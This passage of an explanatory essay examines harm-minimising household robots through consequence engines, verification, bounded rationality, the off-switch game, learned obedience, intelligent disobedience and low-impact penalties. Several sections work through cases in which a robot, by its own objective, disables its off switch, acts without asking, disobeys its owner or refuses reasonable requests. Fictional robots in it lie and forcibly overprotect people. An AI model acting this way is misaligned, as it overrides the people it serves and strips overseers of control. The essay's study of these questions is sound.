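The robot goes ahead right and bumps into the human, because no other action keeps the human out of the hole. If the human were going to fall whatever the robot did, all four scores would be 10 and the robot would go back to its own business. (On the real robots, the team replaced these scores with functions that pull the robot towards its goal, and more strongly towards anyone in imminent danger.)

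This is Asimov's inaction clause with a very narrow scope. The robot protects one or two individuals from one hazard, looks ten seconds ahead, and can help only by driving somewhere. Even so, there were too many possible actions to simulate. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second allowed 300 simulated seconds, or 30 actions of ten seconds each. That was too few to cover the whole 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena, so the team picked 30 points in a one-metre square around the hole and the goal.

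The engine worked well within those limits. The robot avoided the hole on every run, and when one "human" headed for the hole, the robot always saved it. The team then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once, from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the robot saved at least one in about 58% and both in 9%.

In a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) reports 16 runs with one rescue, 3 with two and 14 with none, although there was clearly time to save one. He writes that the robot "sometimes dithers". It starts towards one human, notices the other, changes course, and reaches neither in time. The original paper describes the same behaviour without using that word, in a run where the engine favoured neither human and the robot tried to rescue both. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the engine runs continuously,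 so the robot can change its decision every half second.

The robot dithered because it decided afresh every half second and had no reason to stick with its last decision. The engine evaluated all 30 actions on time, so the dithering doesn't show that 30 were too many. The successful runs were mostly due to noise, because small differences in position and timing made one human's danger show up first. A robot that counted harm to everyone would face near-ties like this all the time.

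A random tie-breaker would probably have helped. A reader's comment under Winfield's post quotes Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing an exact tie chooses at random and then sticks to its choice. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any such rule because they thought it should be based on ethics, not engineering. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a kitchen almost any tie-breaker would be better than saving nobody, which happened in 14 of the 33 runs.

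### Who writes the list?

The next version considered far fewer actions. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used small humanoid NAO robots and gave the engine at most five options. Two were the marked locations in the arena, and the other three were points along the human's predicted path where the robot might step in. They kept the list short so that the robot could respond quickly, and cited evidence that people also weigh only two or three strategies at a time. The engine enforced its best option only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the second best, which prevented the robot from switching over trivial differences. The tests included only one human, so they don't show whether this margin would stop the dithering, and it could not resolve an exact tie between two rescues.

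Five options are enough only if they include the right one. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that the controller supplying the options must already have been using ethical considerations implicitly. Someone had already worked out that the robot should help by standing in the human's path.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, moved this job into a separate planner. If every task the controller suggests would leave the human too close to danger, the planner adds three more: the earliest point on the human's path that the robot can reach in time, and two points further along. They think that listing every possible behaviour, as the first engine did, will be impractical in most settings. They also concede that their own shortcut "does not generalize well",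 because it needs a suitable rule for each kind of danger (intercepting someone would not help with a gas leak, for example).

### What the proofs cover

Testing a robot like this is expensive, and mistakes are easy to make. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, notes that a typing error in the NAO robot's scoring code could reverse its priorities. Model checking offers a stronger guarantee than testing, because a program checks whether a property holds in every state that a model of the system can reach.

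Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the two-human experiment on a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a human never fell in if the robot believed that human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them. They could not prove that no human ever fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human.

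In the same model, human 2 still fell into the hole 71.9% of the time. The robot's first move was always to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, where the hole blocked its way to human 2. Both results are correct, because the proof covers only what the robot does when it has a path. Dennis and colleagues list a closely related limitation. Their engine simulates one action at a time, so it can't detect that an action will lead to a situation where every remaining option is bad.

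They also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the human collides, the robot falls, and the robot collides. Across all 65,536 cases, the engine selected an action that put a human in the hole only when every other action did too.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a similar check on the robot with the separate planner. The robot had two or three candidate tasks, and for each of Asimov's laws the model checker tried every way of ranking one task above another or level with it. The robot chose a task that broke the Third Law only when every alternative broke the First or the Second.

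These are real guarantees about choosing from a list, but they hold only if someone else has supplied the candidate actions and correctly predicted what each would do. A robot with two candidates, "rinse the plate" and "dry the plate", could pass such a check while the guest burned a hand, because "warn the guest" was never on the list. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, writing that in an unpredictable world nobody can show that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons.

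### When should it stop thinking?

A longer list would be less likely to leave out the right action, but the robot would need more time to go through it. The guest's hand keeps moving towards the pan while the robot compares plans. If the robot's objective counts harm that it merely allows, a burn during that time counts too, because the inaction clause makes no exception for deliberation.

The robot therefore has to decide when to stop searching. It should stop when another second of thought would do less good than another second of action. But to know when that is, it has to estimate what another second of thought would turn up, and that estimate also takes time.

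A long horizon makes the problem worse. Suppose the best plan so far would prevent v units of harm per second from now until T seconds from now. Searching for one more second costs v. If the robot expects that second to improve the plan by a fraction ε, the gain is εv(T − 1), so it should keep searching as long as

ε > 1/(T − 1).

With T = 10, as in the consequence engine, another second of thought has to improve the plan by more than 11% to be worthwhile. If the robot looks a year ahead, an improvement of one part in 31 million is enough. So a robot with no limit on its horizon has more plans to search and a reason to search for longer. It might well notice the guest and the pan but keep thinking, because it expects a slightly better long-term plan to be worth more than preventing one burned hand.

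A robot can partly solve this problem by thinking and acting at the same time. The consequence engine runs in parallel with the controller, so the robot keeps moving while the engine works. A household robot could likewise wash up while it plans. This avoids most of the delay from thinking when the robot is already doing something useful, but it helps less when the robot has to choose between staying at the sink and walking to the door.

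Designers can also set a deadline to suit the situation. Dennis and Fisher mention a robot that watches people with Parkinson's disease talk with their carers, and steps in when a conversation goes badly. It has more time to reason than a robot that must prevent an accident. But the deadline has to come from outside the objective, since a robot that only minimises harm would ignore it whenever more reasoning seemed worthwhile.

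### Bounded rationality and rules of thumb

The economist Herbert Simon argued that we should judge a decision-maker by how well it uses the time, information and computing power it has, which he called bounded rationality. Like a person, a well-designed robot would do the dishes without first comparing 7.8 × 10¹³ plans.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, apply this idea to moral reasoning. They distinguish breadth, which is how much of the moral world an agent represents, from depth, which is how many steps ahead it follows the consequences. They measure breadth b as the number of people or groups plus the number of direct links between them, and depth H as the number of steps. In their simplest model, an agent with a computing budget B must satisfy

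αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B,

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. For a fixed budget, more breadth therefore means less depth.

In a family of four where everyone affects everyone else, there are 4 people and 6 links, so b = 10. A street of 100 people linked in the same way has 4,950 links, so b = 5,050. If p = 1 and the α term is negligible, a computing budget that lets the robot look 505 steps ahead for the family lets it look only one step ahead for the street. The real trade-off may be harsher, because the simple model that Kanwal and colleagues use leaves out the number of courses of action the agent compares. They say that the computation needed for planning also depends on this number, which in the worst case grows exponentially with depth. This growth led to the figure of two and a half years in the kitchen example.

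Considering fewer actions or looking fewer steps ahead can lead to mistakes. In one of their examples, a moderator wants to reduce polarisation in a network of two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, sanctioning the connector along with the extremists seems best. Over ten steps, resentment has time to build up, and sanctioning only the extremists is better. If the moderator saves effort by treating the extremists and the connector as one group, sanctioning only the extremists is no longer an option, however far ahead the moderator looks.

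Kanwal and colleagues treat moral theories as different ways of allocating limited computation. Act utilitarianism adds up the welfare of as many people as possible, while care ethics examines one person's relationships closely. Rule-based ethics reduces the search by excluding actions in advance, and virtue ethics relies on learned habits without looking ahead. A household robot could use either of the last two. For example, calling out whenever someone reaches for something hot would protect the guest's hand without any search.

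Rules can also exclude actions that a robot should take. Dennis and Fisher simulated a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people from a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, under which a bad effect may not be the means to a good one. The home had only four choices: turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both, or do neither. People could leave only if they could see, so it obviously should have done both. But the designers had given lighting a small negative value because it uses electricity. That made the lights a bad means to a good end, so the rule prohibited them, and the home did not evacuate anyone. Kanwal and colleagues expect this kind of failure to get worse as scope grows, because more people and longer horizons create more ways to break a rule. In the extreme case, no permissible action is left.

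Bounded rationality is a good answer to the complaint that the robot could never finish its search, but a much weaker reason to expect the robot to stay in the kitchen. The plan "work for a neighbour and send the wages to an aid agency" takes very little search to find, so a robot with hardly any time to think could still run into the Somalia problem. Computing limits also loosen as hardware improves, and Kanwal and colleagues recommend building systems whose moral reasoning expands as their capacity grows. Someone who wants the robot to focus on the household would have to limit its goal as well as its search.

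### Letting a language model shorten the list

Recent planners for household robots often use a language model to choose which actions to consider. Xu and colleagues keep only actions on objects that the goal mentions, drop those that are physically impossible, and use the model to remove any that make no sense at that point, such as closing a cupboard just after opening it. In their tests, a basic search took 180 steps on average and completed 64% of tasks. Prioritising plans that had already met more of the goal cut the average to 112 steps, and adding the language model's filter cut it to 55, with 80% of tasks completed.

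The filter may remove an action the robot needs, and few papers count how often this happens. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) does. It uses a public catalogue of objects to derive rules about what a robot can do with each one, for example whether the object opens or can hold things. These rules rejected a necessary action in 17 of 100 correct plans for household tasks. They were still worth keeping, because removing them made seven tasks fail and fixed none.

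Designers have several ways to guard against such omissions. *TaskGround* (2026) has the language model pick out the relevant part of a house and tells it to include tools and containers that the request only implies. *SCOUT* (2026) adds extra actions to the model's list in case the model has left out a useful object or direction. *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (2026) checks that the shortened problem still has a solution and that the solution works in the original problem, and sends any error back to the model. *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (Sakçak and Verdoja, 2026) sets out formal conditions that a simplified map of a home must meet to be good enough, one of which is that any plan found on it must be feasible in the full version.

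All of these safeguards concern whether the robot can still complete its task, so they would not detect a filter that left out the guest. Xu and colleagues assume that handling objects outside the goal does not help to complete the task. That is true when the task is washing a plate, but the hot pan and the guest's hand are outside the goal too. *PRISM* (2026) allows actions only on objects that the robot can currently see, in rooms it can get to. This rules out actions on objects that do not exist, but it also stops the robot from acting directly on a pan smoking in the next room.

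A filter like this also needs a task to filter by. If the instruction is "wash the dishes", the language model can safely ignore the bookshelf. But almost nothing is certain to be irrelevant to "minimise harm" with no limit on scope, and Xu and colleagues say that their method does not handle open-ended instructions. The model could still produce a short list, but its guess about what matters would then in effect limit the robot's scope in a way nobody had chosen.

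For ordinary chores, a designer could keep actions involving people and known hazards on the list whatever the task. Adding eight such actions to the 12 for the dishes gives 20⁵ = 3.2 million five-step plans, which would take about three seconds to search. That is too slow when someone's hand is near a hot pan. However, the robot could check for danger one action ahead, as the consequence engine does, which would take only 20 simulations. It could then use the longer search only for the dishes.

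## Would it still follow instructions?

Harriet may order the robot to do something other than the least harmful action on its list. Asimov's Laws settle such conflicts by lexical priority, which means a lower rule counts only when the higher rule leaves a tie. Obedience ranks below preventing harm, so her order matters only when several actions tie for least harm.

### How often do harms tie?

Suppose Harriet tells the robot to wash the glasses before the plates. If the robot sorts harm only into "none", "minor" and "serious", it finds no difference between the two orders and does as she asked. If it estimates expected harm to six decimal places, it might score glasses first at 0.000312 and plates first at 0.000309, because a glass that sits on the rack for longer is slightly more likely to break. It would then wash the plates first, so measuring harm more precisely makes it less obedient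 even though its rules are the same.

Her order could still happen to be the least harmful action. If it is no better informed than the n alternatives, each of the n + 1 actions is equally likely to have the lowest score, so hers does with probability 1/(n + 1). That is 1 in 12 if the robot considers only the 12 actions that matter for the dishes, and 1 in 600 if it considers everything it could do in the kitchen. The chance falls further with every person, place or phone number added to the robot's scope.

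An order can be more or less likely than a randomly chosen action to be the least harmful option. An order to fry chips is less likely to be, since frying is riskier than most things a robot could do in a kitchen. An order is more likely to be if Harriet has thought about safety herself. If she picked the least harmful of m actions, and the robot adds n more of the same general quality, hers is still the least harmful with probability m/(m + n). If she considered 10 actions and the robot adds 590, the probability is only 1 in 60.

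The user's knowledge helps more than the number of options she weighs. Suppose she tells the robot not to use the blue pan. The robot had put the chance that the pan's handle was loose at 1%. It estimates that she would give this order 90% of the time if the handle were loose, and 2% of the time otherwise, for instance because she prefers another pan. Her order raises the robot's estimate that the handle is loose to about 31%, and it picks another pan.

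But the robot has treated Harriet's order only as evidence that the pan's handle was loose, and a note from a plumber would have had the same effect. If it then checks the handle and finds it firm, the order no longer gives it a reason to avoid the pan, even if Harriet simply doesn't want anyone to use it.

Ignoring her might also upset her, and the robot could count that as harm. This would probably be reason enough to follow her instructions about the glasses and the plates, but her annoyance is a much smaller harm than a death in Somalia.

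A designer could instead have the robot follow orders to take any action whose expected harm is within some margin of the lowest. This works well if only harm in the kitchen counts. With no limit on scope, the action with the lowest expected harm might be saving a stranger's life, which the earlier example valued at 1,000 units. The robot could then follow an order to do a chore only if the margin were about 1,000 units too, and a margin that wide would also let Harriet order it to kill someone.

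### An order to stay out of the radiation

In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", robots kept rushing in to rescue technicians from harmless doses of radiation. Before trying to change the First Law, the technicians ordered the robots "strictly and harshly" to stay out, which made no difference. They also explained that a man could safely stay in the field for half an hour, but the robots answered that he might forget and stay for an hour.

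Under lexical priority, no order can override that answer. Even the slightest chance of forgetting makes leaving the man there more harmful than pulling him out. The urgency of the order matters only if the harms are equal, and the interrupted work doesn't count at all.

Later in the story, the robots do respond to an argument about harm. The robopsychologist Susan Calvin has a weight dropped towards a man while the robots watch from behind cables that they believe will electrocute them. None of them moves, because one robot has persuaded the others that a robot that dies on the way saves nobody and can't help anyone afterwards. The same reasoning would have kept them out of the stronger radiation fields, where a robot's brain collapsed before the robot reached the technician. Someone who needs cooperation from a robot like this should give it reasons about harm, because it ranks those above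 all others.

Removing the inaction clause restores obedience. Gerald Black, a physicist who works with the modified robots, reports that they have never refused an order, though they tell him when they think he is wrong. But he had already lost his temper with one of them and told it to "go lose yourself". It hides among 62 identical-looking robots and lies about its identity, and the base stops work for about a week. The robot did exactly what Black said, so obedience can also cause problems when a robot can't tell an order from a figure of speech.

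### Machines that guard people from harm

Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), published in the same magazine four months after "Little Lost Robot", takes the duty to protect much further. Its robots, the humanoids, have a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". The directive lists obedience before protection, but in practice the humanoids put protection first.

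In Williamson's story, Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, tells a humanoid that he prefers to run his own business and take care of himself. It replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive. Another tells him that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings", and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. When the humanoids rebuild his house, they leave the knobs off the doors. He objects that he wants to get into the bathroom without calling one of them, and a humanoid tells him that human beings have no need to open doors.

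The essay *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) lists other things the humanoids forbid. Underhill's wife is not allowed to cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, or to read novels, because they are about unhappy people in danger. A robot that reasoned this way would protect the guest from the hot pan by keeping everyone out of the kitchen.

Stoddard points out that Asimov's and Williamson's machines follow almost the same rules, and he traces the difference in outcome to politics. In his reading, Asimov's robots resemble government agencies as American liberals of the time saw them, and Williamson's humanoids resemble those agencies as conservatives saw them. That may explain why the two writers told such different stories, but the machines also differ. The humanoids share one brain that "knows all that happens on many worlds", so they can act on every small risk, not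 just on dangers in front of them.

If a designer tries to fix this by counting lost freedom as a harm, a robot can reduce that harm either by letting people cook or by making them stop minding the ban on cooking. As Stoddard recounts, the humanoids do the second by operating on the brains of people who find their protection frustrating, to remove the impulse to rebel. A designer would therefore also have to count changing what people want as a harm in itself, even if they are content afterwards.

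Both stories needed a plot, so they aren't evidence of how likely any of this is. They do show that nothing in the rules prevents it.

### The off-switch game

An owner whose robot ignores instructions may try to turn it off. A robot that treats "minimise harm" as its complete and final objective has a reason to resist, because it can't prevent any harm once it is off. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with any fixed objective to defend itself against interference. He proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it can learn from their attempts to stop it.

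*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this would lead a robot to defer, which means leaving a decision to a human, including whether to switch the robot off. The robot in the paper is considering an action but doesn't know how much that action is worth to its owner. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the owner its plan and wait. If it waits, the owner either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

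Suppose the robot plans to throw out all the unlabelled jars in Harriet's fridge. This is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6, because it spares her food poisoning, and −10 with probability 0.4, because one of the jars contains her medicine.

| Robot's choice | Jars are spoiled (0.6) | Jar holds medicine (0.4) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throw them out at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
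| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask Harriet, who knows what is in them | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is worth 4 more than acting, which is the expected loss that Harriet would prevent (0.4 × 10). The robot should ask even if it is 99% sure that the jars are spoiled, since acting is then worth 9.8 and asking 9.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the owner always chooses correctly, a robot that wants what is best for her never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

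This is an elegant result, but it relies on Harriet being right. Suppose that she makes the correct choice with probability c, whatever the jars contain. Asking is then worth

0.6 · c · 10 − 0.4 · (1 − c) · 10 = 10c − 4,

which is more than 2 only if c is above 0.6. More generally, if the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot's own best guess is right with probability p, it should ask only when c > p. It defers to Harriet only if she is right more often than it is. As the robot gets better at predicting what is good for her, it has less and less reason to ask.

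Sometimes we want a robot to disregard instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the same calculation would lead a robot to disregard a forgetful adult, or any adult it wrongly considers forgetful.

Their own model of human error is more forgiving, because their owner makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking over the robot's next best choice is then

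Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the owner lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has a strong reason to ask if it is very unsure and the owner's choices closely track what is good for her, but not if it is confident and expects her to overrule it more or less at random.

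Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that the bell curve and the formula for human error are unrealistic, and that the original analysis treats the human as an irrational player. These objections apply to the formula for Δ, but not to the proof for an owner who always chooses correctly, which needs no bell curve, or to the comparison of c with p.

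*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the setting more realistic. The human signals a preference, and the robot uses a learned model to estimate how much the human values each outcome before it decides whether to defer. With a fully rational human, the robot never disables its off switch. With a human who makes mistakes, it leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those values. This holds for several models of human error, including cases where outcomes have several scores that can't be combined into one. The practical advice is to avoid learning methods that give one estimate with no measure of uncertainty. That seems right, but uncertainty alone isn't enough to make a robot defer. In the fridge example, the robot is quite uncertain at p = 0.6 and still wouldn't ask an owner who was right only half the time.

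A designer also can't solve the problem by making the robot extremely unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched how much it didn't know. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to ask but made it worse at its job. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a household robot has a great many.

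The game also leaves out other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide. Suppose Harriet is right 90% of the time, and the robot has a sensor that detects spoiled food with 95% accuracy. After either reading, the robot is at least 92% sure what is in the jars, so asking her no longer helps.

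### What if the harm falls on strangers?

In the off-switch game, the action's value is its value to the owner, so her choice can be expected to be informative. Open-ended harm minimisation counts the action's value to everyone. Suppose the robot has a 60% chance of helping a distant stranger by 10 units and a 40% chance of harming them by 10, and Harriet knows nothing about the stranger. Her answer is then no better than a coin toss (c = 0.5). Asking her is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so the robot acts without asking.

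Robbie's trip to Somalia is a worse case, because Harriet will probably refuse. Robbie already knew she wanted dinner, so her refusal gives it no new information about whether the trip would do any good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a robot has less reason to defer to an owner who almost always switches it off, whatever it proposes. If Harriet is certain to say no, asking her has the same effect as Robbie switching itself off.

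Switching off an open-ended harm minimiser also loses all the help it could have given afterwards. The game leaves this out by giving switching off a value of 0. In the fridge example, suppose that the robot would prevent 20 units of harm to strangers if it stayed on for the rest of the day. If Harriet decides as before, asking is now worth 6 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so by its own objective the robot should throw out the jars without asking, even though it would be wrong about the medicine 40% of the time.

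The robot is more likely to keep deferring to Harriet when she knows or cares about the people affected. She may know that the neighbour has a nut allergy, or have worked for an aid agency and seen well-meant help go wrong. In such cases the robot can learn something from her "no" about the harm to them. It could also ask the people affected. The guest reaching for the pan can say that he has an oven glove. But the robot can't consult everyone its actions might affect, and when the answers it gets conflict, it still has to decide how to weigh one person against another.

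A designer could keep the original result by having the robot serve only Harriet, but this is the loyal robot that delayed the secretary-general's plane. It would let her stop it, but she might not want to, and the passengers would have no say. The designer could instead rank deference above the robot's other aims from the start, so that Harriet's authority doesn't depend on how much she knows.

### What a robot learns from being told

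The off-switch game involves a single decision, but a household robot would receive orders for years and could learn from them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot in this position in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. At each step, a human orders an action. The robot's goal is to satisfy her preferences, but it isn't told what they are. It infers them from her orders so far, then takes the action that best fits its estimate, even if she has just ordered a different one.

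They compared the inferring robot with one that follows every order. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the inferring robot does better on average, provided its model of her is right and it makes the best use of the evidence. It can only do better by sometimes disobeying, since a robot that always obeys is limited by her judgement. In the long run it follows exactly the orders that are best for her, so if 80% of her orders are, it follows about 80% of them.

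In simulations with 10 possible actions, the robot that inferred what the human wanted obeyed her less and less as it learned. The more mistakes she made, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying her, but the longer it took to reach that gain, because her orders were less reliable evidence of what she wanted.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a faulty model. Their robot describes each action by a list of features that the human might care about. If the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it should have but still did better than if it had always obeyed. If the list left out features the human did care about, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than if it had simply followed orders. So Harriet's robot might treat her order to keep a chipped mug as a mistake and throw the mug out, because its list covers hygiene and breakages but not the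 fact that her grandmother gave her the mug.

A robot that cares only about harm has the shortest possible list of features. Milli and colleagues show that their robot never follows an order unless some possible set of preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. When harm is the only feature and less is always better, only the least harmful order can meet this condition. The 1/(n + 1) calculation therefore applies again, and no amount of experience with Harriet would improve the odds, because the robot cannot record that she likes the mug.

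They also found a way for a robot to detect when its list is too short. A common method of estimating her preferences is to pick whichever ones would make her orders so far most likely. A robot using this method should nearly always follow her first order. It can therefore obey everything for a trial period while checking how often its estimate agrees with a first order. If the two often disagree, its model is probably missing something, and it should carry on obeying. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

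Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. This is sensible advice when the owner is the one who might be harmed. But their model, like the off-switch game, assumes that the robot and the human have the same interests, so the result doesn't show whether a robot should obey an owner whose orders are bad for someone else.

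### When is a robot right to refuse?

Few people would want a robot that obeyed every order. A care-home robot shouldn't give one resident another's medical records, and a driverless car shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual. *When Robots Say No* (2025) introduces the "empathic ethical disobedience" benchmark for refusals.

The best-known model for a robot that refuses instructions comes from guide dogs, which learn to disobey a command that would put their handler in danger. Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone turned the idea into five steps for robots. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), a competition entry, applies these steps to the case of Mohammed, a resident with breathing problems and depression. Smoking is forbidden in the home, and he misses it. He asks a robot to help him relax and to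 fetch his bag, which may contain cigarettes, from the next room.

1. The robot has standing objectives, including residents' physical and mental health.
2. It works out what Mohammed wants now, which is to relax.
3. It works out how he means to do it. It offers him chewing gum that is already in the room, he insists on the bag, and it concludes that he wants to smoke.
4. It checks the plan against its standing objectives and finds a conflict with his health.
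5. It looks for a way out of the conflict. It declines to fetch the bag, explains why, and suggests gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

The entry proposes tests of this robot design but reports none. Paster and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. The bag might contain a phone that Mohammed finds relaxing. His insistence rules out gum, but we would expect him to insist whether he wanted the phone or the cigarettes. The design also assumes that he shares the robot's concern for his health, but he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. It doesn't specify when the robot is right to disobey or what it should do when several people disagree.

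Mohammed's request makes a weaker case for refusal than the medical records do. He is an adult asking for his own bag, and a robot that withholds it on a guess about his health is behaving a little like a humanoid. With the records, the robot would itself be harming someone who never gave the order. The home's smoking ban is probably a better reason to refuse Mohammed than his health is, but then the robot should refuse to bring him cigarettes and be willing to bring him a phone, and it could ask which he wants.

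Refusing an order is also very different from acting on one's own initiative, although a harm-minimising robot might do either for the same reason.

| Situation | Refusing | Acting on its own initiative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mohammed asks for his bag | Leaves the bag where it is | Searches the bag and throws away the cigarettes |
| Harriet asks for chips | Declines to fry them | Locks her out of the kitchen |
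| Harriet wants the plane delayed | Does nothing to the plane | Reports her to the airline |

To decide whether to refuse an order, a robot only has to compare the ordered action with standing still. It can refuse if the order would make somebody much worse off, and otherwise obey, even if it could be doing many better things. An order to wash the glasses first passes this test easily, and the 1/(n + 1) problem never arises. A robot that takes initiative has to search everything else it might do, so it must again weigh Harriet's order against all those alternatives.

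A mistaken refusal is also usually easier to put right. Harriet can fry her own chips if the robot won't, but she can't easily get back into a kitchen it has locked. This only holds if the person can manage without the robot. If Mohammed can't walk, refusing to bring his bag keeps it from him, and refusing to bring someone's insulin could kill them.

An order to switch off needs separate treatment from other orders, because a robot that refuses it will keep doing whatever worried its owner. A designer could let the robot refuse harmful tasks but never a shutdown, as long as young children, such as the toddler in the car, can't order one.

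A robot that could only obey or refuse would not warn the guest reaching for the hot pan, because nobody had ordered it to. The modified robots in "Little Lost Robot" at least spoke up when they thought people were wrong. Harriet would probably want her robot to warn the guest too, and letting it call out gives it far less power over her guests than letting it grab them.

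## What if the robot minimises its own impact instead?

To refuse a harmful order, or to carry out a harmless one without wrecking the kitchen, a robot has to judge how much damage its own plan would do. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, tried to build that judgement into a planning program. Starting from Asimov's First Law, they asked four questions:

1. How can a designer define harm precisely?
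2. How can a machine avoid harmful actions without an impossibly long computation?
3. What should it do when avoiding harm conflicts with its goals?
4. When should it stop a human from harming herself?

### Things to leave alone and things to put back

Weld and Etzioni have the designer define harm by listing two kinds of condition. No step of the plan may make a *dont-disturb* condition false. The machine may make a *restore* condition false, but should make it true again by the end. For a kitchen robot, "the glasses are intact" could be a dont-disturb condition and "the cupboards are closed" a restore condition.

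The robot ranks orders below avoiding damage and above tidiness. If it is told to clear a shelf and can only do so by smashing the glasses on it, it refuses. If Harriet tells it to leave a cupboard open to air, it does, even though closing the cupboard would be tidier.

Both kinds of condition refer to the world as it was when the robot received its command. The robot doesn't have to mend a glass that was already broken, or close cupboards that the guests leave open. A robot that stands still therefore satisfies every condition on the list, and none of them gives it a reason to look for things to improve.

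The planner checks each action before adding it to a plan. In one example, a program must free up disk space without deleting files that have no backup on tape. If deleting a file would break this rule, the planner can copy it to tape first, or drop the deletion and look for another way to free up space. The checks are fairly quick, since the planner accepts any plan that achieves the goal and breaks no condition. A planner that had to find the least harmful plan might have to examine every possible plan.

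Weld and Etzioni left the inaction clause open, but they suggest that a designer could attach a name to each condition. With "self" attached to "the glasses are intact", the machine avoids breaking glasses. With "Sam", it tries to stop Sam from breaking them, and with "everyone", it tries to stop everybody. They warn that the machine can't tell what other people are trying to achieve, so it might tidy away the flour while someone is still baking. They add that people would probably find it extremely annoying, and that because it can't detect every danger, it might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for harms it could prevent. Leaving the clause out was reasonable for a program that manages files, but it is harder to defend for a robot working near a hot pan.

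A list of conditions also protects only what the designer thought of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase of water because it is in the way. A designer can forbid that, but the robot might damage many other things in the room, such as the electrical sockets and the walls. Such damage is a side effect, a change the robot causes that its task did not call for.

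### Putting a price on change

The alternative is to discourage change in general. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the robot the objective

U = u − μR.

Here u is the score for the task, such as how much of the washing-up gets done, and R measures how far the robot moves the world from a baseline. μ is the number of points deducted from the task score for each unit of change, so μR is the impact penalty.

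A large part of the appeal is that the robot doesn't need to know which changes are bad. This helps because people agree more about the size of a change than about its value. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) remark that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed on whether invading Poland was impactful, though not on whether it was good.

A penalty is also more flexible than a ban. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that a robot forbidden to do anything irreversible could never make an omelette, however much somebody wanted one. With a penalty, the robot can break a few eggs when somebody wants an omelette enough, but still won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

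Suppose the robot has two plans for the dishes. Plan A finishes everything but is rough on the crockery. Plan B is gentler and leaves one burnt pan to soak.

| Plan | Task score u | Impact R | U at μ = 0.5 | U at μ = 2 | U at μ = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: finish everything | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −3 |
| B: leave the pan to soak | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.875 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

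B scores 0.1 lower than A on the task but has 0.15 less impact, so it beats A once μ exceeds 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67. Doing nothing beats B once 0.05μ exceeds 0.9, which means μ must be above 18.

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to be bounded, with a score close to the maximum fairly easy to reach. If u can't exceed 1, then at μ = 2 no plan with an impact above 0.1 can beat plan B. Without the bound, the robot could outweigh the penalty by raising u far enough. If every clean plate earned a point, taking over the neighbours' kitchens to wash 1,000 plates, with an impact of 100, would score 1,000 − 200 = 800.

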